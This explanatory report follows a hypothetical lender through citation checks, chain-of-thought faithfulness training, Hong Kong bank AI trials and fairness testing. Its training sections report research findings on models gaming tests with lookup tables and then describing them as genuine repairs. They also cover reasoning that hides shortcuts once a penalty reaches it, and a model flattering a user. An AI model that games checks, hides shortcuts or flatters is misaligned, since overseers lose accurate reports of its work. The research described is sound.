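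The share of answers that came from memory was 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models, 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters), and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

The rates depend on how much the date was changed. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the rate was 4.6% when the date changed by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it changed by 120 to 200 years. A model may read an implausible date and reject it, so some of the answers counted as memory may have involved reading the passage. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen reported the altered date, gave the real one too and questioned the source.

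Small oversights can also distort this test. Abbas and colleagues at first left the old dates in the passages' titles, where the model could still read them, and this roughly doubled the measured rates. A lender that edits its minimum income for the test should also change the figure in the headings.

Abbas and colleagues also tested standard software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It was no better than chance at identifying answers that came from the model's memory. They attribute this to the model choosing a citation that agrees with its remembered answer, which would defeat the check in ordinary use. But in this experiment they had removed the old date from every passage, so no citation could agree with it, and a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The result is better evidence that these checkers miss wrong dates than it is for the researchers' explanation.

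### Removing passages one at a time

Another test is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer. If $c$ is the full context and $c_{-i}$ is the context without passage $i$, the effect of that passage is

$$e_i = \log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x, c_{-i})$$

Suppose the assistant receives three passages and answers that the minimum income is £30,000. The table shows the probability of that answer in two situations:

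| Passages removed | Only the income rules contain the figure | The customer guide repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Income rules | 30% | 89% |
| Customer guide | 90% | 89% |
| Opening hours | 90% | 90% |
| Income rules and customer guide | 30% | 30% |

When only the income rules contain the figure, removing them has an effect of log(0.90/0.30) = 1.10 and removing either of the others has none, so the test correctly identifies the source. When the customer guide repeats the figure, removing either page has an effect of only 0.01, because the model can still read the figure in the other. Someone who removed one passage at a time would wrongly conclude that the answer came from memory.

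Long documents often repeat the same fact. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the official source. For financial reports, it was 14 of 26 questions. The researchers then selected questions of this kind that four models had answered correctly, and hid the official source. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct, but were no longer correct once every copy of the fact was hidden. Each percentage rests on only 25 to 32 questions. Hiding every copy can show that an answer depends on the fact, but it can't show which copy the model read.

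One response is to calculate Shapley values, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) does. This method adds the passages in every possible order and averages each passage's effect. In the example, the income rules add 1.09 if they come before the customer guide and 0.01 if they come after, so their average is 0.55, as is the guide's. Both pages receive credit, but the equal split comes from the averaging and doesn't show that the model used them equally. The number of combinations also doubles with each extra passage, so the method is practical only for a few passages.

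Removing a passage can leave an answer unchanged because the model can still draw on its memory, just as it can draw on another copy of the passage. In Abbas and colleagues' altered-date experiment, the effects of removing single passages barely distinguished answers that came from memory from those that used the passages. Given one answer of each kind, this method ranked them correctly 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the model's predictions for the date itself with and without all the passages did better, at 79% on average.

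However, that comparison mostly detects what the model already knows. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen could produce 220 of the tested facts without any passages, and it still followed the altered passage for 191 of them. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector isn't accurate enough to use. The methods also need the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal. For short answers, the lender could estimate them by running the assistant many times.

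### What can a reader do with a citation?

An applicant asking about policy may not need to know whether the model used the page it cites. If the current policy page gives a minimum of £30,000, an answer of £30,000 is right even if the figure came from the model's training data. The applicant still needs to know that the page is current, and checking that it supports the answer won't establish that. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the source passage and the source's reliability.

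Citing a supporting page isn't enough to explain a decision. When the assistant refers Aisha, it can cite a real rule that it did use, even if it would not have referred her under a different name.

Checking citations also takes time. Checkers for Hirsch and colleagues took about 10 minutes per sentence, so a 30-sentence report would take five hours. Opening one cited page should be much quicker, because those checkers had to compare each sentence with everything an agent had received and classify any error. But Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and those who do may not check the claim. The lender can make checking easier by showing the exact rule beside each sentence, but it should also have staff check a sample of answers, because it can't count on applicants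 to catch the errors.

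## Can a model be trained to explain itself truthfully?

Checking explanations takes staff time, so the lender might prefer to fine-tune the assistant until its explanations are true. Ordinary fine-tuning gives little reason to expect this to work, because it doesn't compare the model's explanations with the actual causes of its answers.

If the lender trains the assistant on past recommendations and the reasons underwriters wrote for them, the assistant learns to write what an underwriter would have written. Even if every underwriter was honest, those reasons describe how the underwriters decided, and the assistant may decide differently. Preference training doesn't solve this, because people comparing two explanations can judge only how plausible they are.

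Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which often rewards only the final answer. If $z$ is the reasoning and $a$ is the answer, training maximises the average reward

$$\sum_{z,a} p(z \mid x;\theta)\; p(a \mid x, z;\theta)\; R(a)$$

The reward $R(a)$ doesn't depend on $z$. Suppose a colleague's note in the file points to the right answer, and the model follows it in two replies but mentions it in only one. Both replies earn the same reward.

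### Ordinary training can make explanations less faithful

Elita Lobo and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning made written reasoning less faithful on average across four datasets. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* shows how this can happen. The study trained Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so the model could score 75% by copying it without doing any arithmetic. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them.

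The study also trained larger Gemma models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing visible tests. The models soon passed nearly all of these tests, but the 4-billion-parameter version passed only about 32% of a hidden set. It had often written a lookup table of the visible test inputs and their expected outputs. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the lookup table and described a genuine repair instead.

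Training can make a model less likely to disclose its use of shortcuts, even when the training itself offers none. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. As training went on, when the model followed a hint, it became less likely to mention it in its reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty's sentence-removal test is more favourable to reinforcement learning. On mathematics, two DeepSeek-R1 models changed their answers 91% to 93% of the time when sentences were removed from their reasoning, compared with under 11% for most general-purpose models. But the test compared different models, not the same model before and after training. An answer can also depend heavily on reasoning that leaves out a hint.

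### Rewarding explanations that predict

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model would do with a different input. Suppose the model declines an application when the file contains a colleague's negative note, but approves it when the note is missing. If the reasoning mentions only a short credit history, a reader would wrongly expect the model to decline the application without the note too. The reader could predict the approval if the reasoning attributed the refusal to the note.

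The training works like this:

1. Make pairs of questions. In the main experiments, one version contains a hint, such as the user's own opinion, and the other doesn't.
2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the original question with the first model's reasoning and answer. If the simulator correctly predicts the answer to the changed question, the reasoning counts as faithful.
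4. If it doesn't, have the first model rewrite its reasoning, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the faithful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely, then repeat the process for up to six rounds.

For faithful reasoning $z^+$ with answer $a^+$, and unfaithful reasoning $z^-$ with answer $a^-$, the loss is

$$-w \log p_\theta(z^+, a^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda\, w \log\big(1 - p_\theta(z^-, a^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

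The weight $w$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. Hase and Potts set $\lambda$ to 0.4. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite.

The training doesn't discourage the model from following hints. In one example, a user asked whether it was morally wrong to have eaten her husband's last donut, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b called it a minor matter and agreed with her. After training, it argued in its reasoning that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match her view, and gave the same answer as before. The model still flattered the user, but its reasoning now showed that it was doing so.

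A model could game a simple count of disclosures by blaming a hint every time. Hase and Potts therefore score disclosure with

$$\sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

Here, recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator identifies, and the false alarm rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the hint. A model that attributed every answer to the hint could reach 100% recall, but its false alarm rate would also be 100%, so it would score zero.

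On four datasets covering logic, ethics and law, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points. On the logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%. The training used LoRA and usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by 1 to 2 points. Hase and Potts estimate that a small version of the experiment costs about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours.

Prompts helped much less than training. For the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, the best prompt scored 25 points below training, even though one of the prompts described the whole test. Rewriting the failed reasoning also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which sampled several replies and rewarded the faithful ones. Rewriting brought the score to 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach that level and made the reasoning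 about a third longer.

### How far does the training carry over?

The gains carried over to hints and subjects not seen in training. On six kinds of hint that Hase and Potts kept for testing, gpt-oss-120b scored 81% after training with rewriting. A smaller version of the model, trained only on general academic questions, improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions. Larger models gained more. On unfamiliar hints, training raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 35% to 61%, and that of one with 235 billion from 35% to 70%.

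But the training barely helped with hints against an option, such as a comment that marks it as incorrect. On these, the large Qwen3 model went from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an option. This matters to the lender because a colleague might well write "don't approve this one".

The improvement was also small for changes other than hints. Hase and Potts had a language model write related questions, for example by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". They kept the pairs where the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator couldn't just solve the question itself. After training, the simulator's accuracy rose by at most about 2 points.

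Not even all of that gain came from better explanations. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved just as much when it saw only the model's original answer and not its reasoning. The model had become more consistent, which made it easier to predict. A lender may welcome consistent decisions, but they don't show that the model's stated reasons are true. On the other two datasets, the benefit of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0.

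Training on either hints or the more general changes also didn't improve explanations for the other. A lender that trained its assistant to disclose the influence of colleagues' notes should therefore not expect it to disclose the influence of names or postcodes.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

The information-flow study doesn't reward explanations at all. It keeps the usual reward for correct answers and changes how the model learns from it, so that whatever affects the answer has to pass through the written reasoning. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning and $A$ the answer. The study sets three requirements:

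- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning settles the answer, so the uncertainty that remains, $H(A \mid Z)$, is low.
- **Completeness:** for someone who has the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so $I(X; A \mid Z)$ is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The quantity in the completeness requirement is

$$I(X; A \mid Z) = H(A \mid Z) - H(A \mid X, Z)$$

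Suppose the assistant's reasoning is only "there are several factors to weigh", which leaves "approve" and "refer" equally likely. The uncertainty $H(A \mid Z)$ is then 1 bit. If the file and the reasoning together make "refer" certain, $H(A \mid X, Z)$ is zero and $I(X; A \mid Z)$ is also 1 bit. All the information that decided between the two answers came from the file and did not appear in the reasoning. If the reasoning were "less than a year in her job, so refer", $H(A \mid Z)$ and $I(X; A \mid Z)$ would both be zero.

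However, reasoning can meet all three requirements and still omit the cause of the answer. Uncertainty can't be negative, so $I(X; A \mid Z)$ can't exceed $H(A \mid Z)$, and any reasoning that fully settles the answer is therefore complete. If Aisha's name leads the assistant to focus on her short time in the job, the name influences the answer through the reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't mention it.

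To measure completeness and necessity in practice, the study calculates how strongly a small change to each token's vector would affect the model's loss on the answer. If $g_t$ is the size of that effect for token $t$, the shares that come from the prompt and from the reasoning are

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in X} g_t}{\sum_t g_t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_{t \in Z} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

If the effects total 30 for the prompt, 60 for the reasoning and 10 for the answer's own tokens, the prompt's share is 30% and the reasoning's is 60%. A more faithful model should have a lower share for the prompt and a higher one for the reasoning. These measures correctly ranked two models, one of which acknowledged hints in 89.4% of the relevant cases and the other in 54.3%. But with only two models, even a random ranking would be correct half the time.

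The study tried four changes to training:

- The update mask prevents the answer's tokens from drawing directly on the prompt while the software calculates the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation alone but stops training from strengthening the direct links between prompt and answer.
- The CoT gradient lets only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.
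- FACT disturbs the model's representation of the prompt during training, in the direction that does the most damage, which makes direct shortcuts less dependable.

In the arithmetic experiment, all four made the reasoning mention the professor's guess much more often. The CoT gradient also clearly increased the number of correct answers when the guess was wrong, so it seems to have both exposed the model's reliance on the guess and reduced it.

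In the programming experiment, three of the four changes made the reasoning reveal lookup tables far more often, while the gradient mask failed. None of the four stopped the model from using the tables. The explanations also weren't entirely honest. In one example, the model trained with the update mask included the whole lookup table in its reasoning but called it a "corrected version" of the program. That description would mislead a reader who trusted it, though a reviewer who knows programming would spot the trick.

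The mathematics experiment gives the best evidence that the effect carries over, because its training involved no hints. With the CoT gradient, the model followed wrong hints about as often as after ordinary training, but its reasoning included the hint's value in about 90% of those cases. All of these models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the two masks required too much computation to use in the mathematics experiment.

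Basu and Chakraborty propose a method that directly rewards the model when removing a reasoning step would change its answer. The method achieved a reward of −0.13, compared with −0.34 for two earlier methods. Because it trains the model to increase this reward, the higher score doesn't show that the model's explanations are more truthful.

### Training models to report on themselves

Researchers have also fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own behaviour. Hase and Potts cite 2024 work by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own answers more accurately than another model could. In 2025 Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe their own computations, including how they would answer if a hint were missing from the question. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it. This suggests that a model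 can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. However, answering a direct question about a hint is easier than mentioning an unexpected influence unprompted.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report how they weighed different features when choosing between options such as imaginary apartments. The lender wants a similar report of how much income, debts and time in a job each count. But the training needs examples where the true weights are known. For its existing assistant, the lender would have to estimate the weights by changing one feature at a time.

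In 2025, Miles Turpin and colleagues took a more direct route, rewriting reasoning that did not mention a hint and fine-tuning the model on the rewritten versions. In a comparison by Hase and Potts, this improved the disclosure score by 5 points, while counterfactual simulation training improved it by 27, possibly because Turpin's method corrected only missing disclosures and simulation training also penalises false ones.

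OpenAI's work on confessions, also from 2025, leaves the answer and its reasoning as they are and adds a separate report after the answer. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to list in this report any instructions it had broken or shortcuts it had taken. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model was not penalised for disclosing a fault. On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. A confession is most likely to help with something the model can identify, such as skipping a required check. If Aisha's name shifted a borderline decision slightly, the model may have no usable information about the effect to report.

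### When a penalty reached the reasoning

OpenAI's separation of the two rewards matters because a model can avoid a penalty for bad behaviour by hiding the behaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned of this risk in 2025, and Google later encountered it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too.

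*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning used related words, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

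If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise applied to shortcuts themselves, it would take 1,260 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones would fall only from 888 to about 801. Anyone who judged progress by the words in the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

Google also found that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't measure how often Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts. Google uses the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

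### Does rewarding prediction avoid the problem?

The penalty backfires because the model can avoid it by hiding the shortcut. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.4 points, a shortcut earns 1, and the developer deducts 0.8 whenever the reasoning reveals a shortcut. An open shortcut then earns 0.2, less than honest work, but a hidden one still earns 1.

Now suppose the developer drops the penalty and adds 0.8 whenever the reasoning lets a reader predict what the model would do if the shortcut were unavailable. Taking the shortcut openly earns 1.8, taking it and hiding it earns 1 because the reasoning misleads the reader, and honest work with an accurate explanation earns 1.2. The model no longer has an incentive to hide the shortcut, but it still earns more by taking it than by doing honest work. If the developer then penalises every shortcut that the reasoning discloses, the incentive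 to hide returns. It is safer to use the disclosures to find the problem and then fix its source, for example by changing the tests so that a lookup table can't pass them.

Rewarding prediction therefore avoids the problem Google described, but it has other weaknesses. The reward covers only the changes that the developer tests. A model can also increase its reward by giving more predictable answers, as happened on two of Hase and Potts's datasets. And because the simulator is a language model, training may favour wording that helps the simulator more than an applicant.

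Small biases are especially hard to expose in this way. Suppose swapping the applicant's name changes 2 of every 100 decisions. A reader who always predicts that the decision will stay the same will be right 98% of the time, so explanations that never mention the name already earn nearly the full reward. Blaming the name every time would make the reader's predictions much worse, and blaming it only in the right two cases requires the assistant to detect those cases. The lender could train only on pairs where the swap changed the decision, so that leaving out the name would reduce the reward more. But it would first have to find enough of those pairs, and it might be simpler to keep names out of the applications.

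## How should the three levers be combined and tested?

According to the HKMA's report of October 2025, the banks in the Hong Kong trials generally couldn't get consistently good output from prompts alone and had to add retrieval or fine-tuning. Small changes to a prompt could alter the output considerably, and it was hard to work out why a prompt worked one time and failed another. The report mostly presents this as the banks' shared experience, without scores, so it doesn't show how far prompts fell short.

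### What the banks combined

The banks used prompts largely to restrict the model. One template limited a chatbot to the product information supplied and had it give a set apology and a phone number if the answer wasn't there. Some prompts also included questions outside the chatbot's scope, with the correct replies.

One bank lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token, to between 0.1 and 0.3. If a token normally has probability $p(y)$, a temperature of $T$ makes its probability proportional to $p(y)^{1/T}$. Suppose the model normally writes "six months" 60% of the time and "three months" 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, it writes "six months" 88% of the time. The answers become more consistent, but they are wrong more often if "three months" is correct.

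Retrieval supplied current facts but slowed replies, and chatbots cited the document and paragraph behind each answer. For fine-tuning, many banks chose LoRA, and one measured an accuracy loss of under 3% compared with full fine-tuning. Another bank found that product names in its training data caused unexpected errors, so it trained the model to write placeholders and filled in the real names and figures from a live database. The lender could likewise train its assistant to write "the minimum income is [MINIMUM]" and have ordinary software insert today's figure.

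One bank's model decided whether two records concerned the same customer, and it could answer "not sure". Those answers were unreliable because the training data contained few ambiguous cases. The bank therefore sent uncertain cases to compliance staff and used their decisions to refine the model. A lender that does this should also send staff a random sample of the model's confident decisions, because otherwise nobody would see its confident mistakes.

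HKMA's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025) compares retrieval to a required reading list, prompts to exam instructions and fine-tuning to a teacher's feedback. The speech calls the combination an "Anti-Hallucination Curriculum", and one bank used it for credit assessment with the aim of making the outputs sound. Users in the trials rated over 70% of the assessments as valuable references, but that rating doesn't show whether the assessments treated applicants equally or gave the right reasons.

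### A score that rewards familiar wording

One bank adapted Qwen3-32B, an open model, to draft suspicious transaction reports, which banks file when they suspect money laundering. The bank compared the drafts with experts' reports using ROUGE and BLEU, two standard measures of word overlap. With a better prompt and a few examples, both scores were below 0.02 out of 1. After fine-tuning on 1,000 annotated narratives, both were above 0.86, which the HKMA describes as excellent performance.

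The simplest version of ROUGE is the share of the expert's words that also appear in the draft. BLEU looks at sequences of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the draft's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the expert's text, and $b$ lowers the score of drafts that are too short.

Suppose the expert wrote: "The customer received HK$900,000 from twelve unrelated accounts and withdrew it in cash the same day." A draft repeats this sentence but gives the amount as HK$90,000. It matches 15 of the 16 words, so its ROUGE score is 0.94. Its BLEU score is

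$$\left(\tfrac{15}{16} \times \tfrac{13}{15} \times \tfrac{11}{14} \times \tfrac{9}{13}\right)^{1/4} = 0.82$$

A second draft reads: "Twelve strangers sent this client HK$900,000, which left as banknotes within hours." It has the right amount but shares only two words with the expert's sentence. Its ROUGE score is 0.13, and its BLEU score is zero because no two-word sequence matches.

The scores therefore show that fine-tuning taught the model to write like the bank's experts, but not that the reports were true, and the HKMA mentions no check of the facts. The size of the jump is also odd. Two English reports on the same case should share more than 2% of their words, so the prompted model may have used a different layout or language, or the bank may have used a strict version of ROUGE that counts only longer sequences. The fine-tuned model's score of 0.86 is very high for free text, so the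 reports may follow a template, or the test cases may have closely resembled the training narratives. It is unclear how much the better prompt helped, because the bank judged the original model's output too poor to score.

HKMA's *Feedback on Suspicious Transaction Reports and Money Laundering Trend* (2026) lists the pattern of fund movements, the accounts and the customer's background among the things a good report should make clear. A better test would compare each amount, date and account number in the draft with the bank's records. Hang Seng Bank ran a similar test in a trial on fraud investigations. According to 信報's *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*, over 90% of the data that its system extracted from synthetic cases matched the reference data. Even that rate may be too low for a whole report, because if each fact has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, only 35% of reports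 with ten facts contain no error.

### A filter that keeps the stereotype

To reduce bias, some banks rewrote customers' questions before passing them to the model. In the HKMA's example, a filter changes "Is this product suitable for an elderly retiree?" to ask about "an individual with a low-risk tolerance and fixed income". The aim is to prevent assumptions based on age.

But the filter itself makes such an assumption. A retired person may have a large portfolio and be happy to take risks, but the model now receives the opposite as a fact. The new wording still hints at age, because many people on fixed incomes are retired. If the product has an upper age limit, the filter has also removed the detail needed to check eligibility. Asking the customer about income and attitude to risk would be better.

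The lender should enter two customers, aged 45 and 70, with the same stated finances, and check whether the complete system gives them the same recommendation. A test that began after the filter would miss the harm.

Another bank did test its chatbot with paired questions that differed in one attribute, such as gender or nationality. It replaced mentions of the attribute in the replies with placeholders, then compared the replies by word overlap, cosine similarity, and a language model's ratings of their clarity and tone. Masking is sensible because otherwise "he" and "she" would count as a difference. But "you do qualify" and "you do not qualify" have almost complete word overlap, and two equally helpful replies may share few words. The lender should compare the decisions first. If it also wants to compare wording, it needs to know how much two replies to the same question differ by chance.

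### A procedure for the lender

The lender could test its assistant like this:

1. Choose one measure each for soundness, fairness and explainability, and set the minimum acceptable result for each, before adapting anything.
2. Collect realistic applications, including borderline ones and ones with different correct decisions, and keep some for the final test.
3. Measure the unadapted model.
4. Change one lever, then rerun all three measures on the same applications.
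5. Test the final combination on the applications kept back, and repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt, documents or settings change.

Tests need to be realistic because bias may appear only when the input resembles real use, as it did when hiring prompts included company details. Choosing the measures before testing stops the lender from later picking whichever one improved.

Suppose the lender gets these results:

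| Version | Correct decisions | Decisions that a name swap changes | Stated reasons that pass a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 70% | 3% | 40% |
| With retrieval | 84% | 3% | 45% |
| With retrieval and fine-tuning on past decisions | 90% | 8% | 42% |

Because the lender tested retrieval and fine-tuning separately, it knows that retrieval alone raised accuracy by 14 points without increasing the effect of names. If it had added both together, it would have seen only that accuracy rose by 20 points and the effect of names by 5. It can now keep retrieval and check the past decisions for prejudice before training on them again.

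One of the Hong Kong banks followed this approach when it fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to find investment opportunities in the news. It started with LoRA, then replaced half the training data with new variations, then switched to full fine-tuning. Because it changed one thing at a time, it could tell which change produced each gain. But it measured only the quality of the analysis, by its logic and its coverage of industries.

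Changing one lever at a time can miss interactions between them. For example, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning raised bias when used together. If each of the three levers is either on or off, there are only eight versions, so the lender can test them all.

It should also test whole tasks. More than 60% of the projects in the second round of Hong Kong trials explored agents, which carry out several steps with some autonomy (卢, 2026, *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*). If errors at each step are independent, an agent that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time gets all five right only 77% of the time.

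香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026) reports that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority is helping to develop a toolkit that banks and supervisors can use to judge whether a particular use of AI is reliable. The other developers are the BIS Innovation Hub, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi central bank. They hope to release it in early 2027.

### How many applications does a fairness test need?

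Suppose the lender gives one set of applications names like Emily's and a separate set names like Aisha's, then compares approval rates. If the approval rate is $p$ and the lender wants to detect a gap of $\Delta$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With an approval rate of 50%, detecting a gap of 12 points requires 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.0144, or about 270 applications per group. Detecting a gap of 2 points, which is six times smaller, requires 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 per group, which is 36 times as many.

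Pairing reduces these numbers. Most of the variation in approvals comes from differences between applicants' finances, and it cancels out if the lender runs each application under both names. What remains is the share of pairs with different decisions, $d$, and the number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{\Delta^2}$$

Suppose the assistant approves only the Emily version in 4% of pairs and only the Aisha version in 2%. Then $\Delta$ is 2 points, $d$ is 6%, and the lender needs about 1,180 pairs instead of 9,800 applications per group. If the two decisions in each pair were unrelated, they would differ half the time, and the formula would give 9,800 pairs.

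Random variation between runs increases $d$, so the lender may need more pairs or several runs of each version. Extra runs can't replace new applications, though, because repeated runs of one file show only how the assistant treats that file.

The bank with the paired questions assessed just over 500 results and considered gender, race, age, nationality and income. If the results were split evenly among these five attributes, each would have about 50 pairs. For a yes-or-no decision, a test with 50 pairs could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 percentage points or more, even if every changed decision favoured the same group.

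A small test that finds no significant gap is weak evidence of fairness. Even with equal approval rates in two groups of 270 applications, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points. Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. A lender that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should confirm any surprising gap on new applications.

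### One model, several verdicts

A large sample doesn't help if the verdict depends on how the tester set up the test. In the August 2026 version of their position paper, Vladimirova and colleagues report scoring 3,200 replies from Qwen2.5-7B for stereotyped keywords. The rate for the worst-scoring group ranged from 4% when the prompt asked for a personnel memo to 23% when it asked for a continued story. When they kept the prompts fixed and changed only the random draws, the rate varied between 9.4% and 12.5%, so a tester with a 10% limit could have passed or failed the model by chance.

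These rates measure how often stereotypes appear, not how unequally the model treats groups. Averaged over all prompts, results for the four groups were nearly the same. The model could therefore exceed a limit on stereotypes and still pass a test of equal treatment.

Vladimirova and colleagues also asked a commercial Mistral model which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was the top manager and which the assistant. The prompt added that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe did not like travelling. With low randomness, the model chose Elena in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26%. With higher randomness, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%, and the researchers conclude that its preference reversed. However, each setting had only 50 answers, so Philippe led by one answer. By a rough calculation, a shift this large would occur about one time in ten even if the setting had no effect.

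The same answers also give reason for caution about the model's explanations. In one, the model described birdwatching as a local hobby that involves little travel. In another, where it chose the other person, it described birdwatching as a hobby that often requires travel. Vladimirova and colleagues interpret this as the model fitting reasons to a choice it has already made. The model could also have sampled different reasoning first and then based its choice on that reasoning. Either way, a reader who saw only one explanation would not know how easily the model could have argued the opposite.

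Image generators are sensitive to wording too. Vladimirova and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing "a person" to "one person" in the prompt altered the demographic makeup of pictures from SDXL and DALL·E 3. In their own small test of Stable Diffusion, more than 85% of the pictures for high-status jobs showed men who appeared white. With 16 pictures per prompt, each picture changes a prompt's result by about 6 percentage points, so the test can reveal a large skew but not measure a small one.

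They propose that developers publish a "Fairness Card" with every fairness claim. It would state the model version, the prompts and paraphrases, the sampling settings, the groups and their combinations, the treatment of refusals, the scoring method and the pass mark. They acknowledge that a developer could still choose flattering prompts, but readers could at least see which prompts were chosen. The lender has a simpler task than a developer because it knows how it will use the model. It can test the exact prompt and settings it plans to use, then try a few paraphrases to see whether the result is stable.

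### Using a model as the judge

Staff can't read thousands of replies, so some of the banks had a language model score them. The HKMA's sample instructions tell this model to rate a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 for fairness, stereotyping and inclusivity, and to give a brief reason for each score.

Such a judge scores one reply at a time. It could give a 5 to both the approval of Emily and the referral of Aisha, because each reply is polite and follows the policy. Only a comparison of the two decisions would reveal the difference.

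Judges also make mistakes, which matter most when the problem is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are biased, and the judge flags 90% of the biased replies and 5% of the others. It flags 18 biased replies and 49 fair ones, which suggests a bias rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. If the lender knows the judge's detection rate $s$ and its false alarm rate $f$, it can correct the figure:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

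To estimate $s$ and $f$, people have to check a sample of replies, including some that the judge passed. They should do this separately for each group, because if the false alarm rate were 5% for one group and 9% for another, the judge's scores would show a gap of about 4 points even if the assistant treated both groups identically. Vladimirova and colleagues warn that automatic scorers have their own biases and recommend checking whether the result holds with a different scorer.

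A judge can also reward imitation. The bank that fine-tuned a model on financial news used a large model to write the reasoning for its training examples. It then used a language model as a judge to compare successive versions on 500 articles, and the judge rated the final version's logic above the previous version's more than 70% of the time. The bank also calculated a "hit rate" against a large model's analysis. If that analysis missed an opportunity and a small model copied the omission, its hit rate would not fall.

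信報 reports that Hang Seng plans to test an "AI judge" that reviews its chatbot's answers before customers see them. If the chatbot makes an error in 5% of replies and the judge misses 20% of those errors, 1% of replies reach customers with a mistake. But if both models tend to misread the same rules, the judge might miss 60% of the errors, and 3% of replies would reach customers with a mistake. The bank should therefore measure the judge on the chatbot's real mistakes, not on errors planted because they are easy to recognise.

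### Which trade-offs recur?

Studies that measure more than one property often show that an improvement comes partly from a change in how often the model answers or approves. Training that removed unsupported claims also made models refuse much more often, and neutral answers about politics left out useful information. The edit that nearly eliminated one hiring model's racial gap also made it accept more applicants. The lender can detect such changes by recording approval, referral and refusal rates alongside its three main measures.

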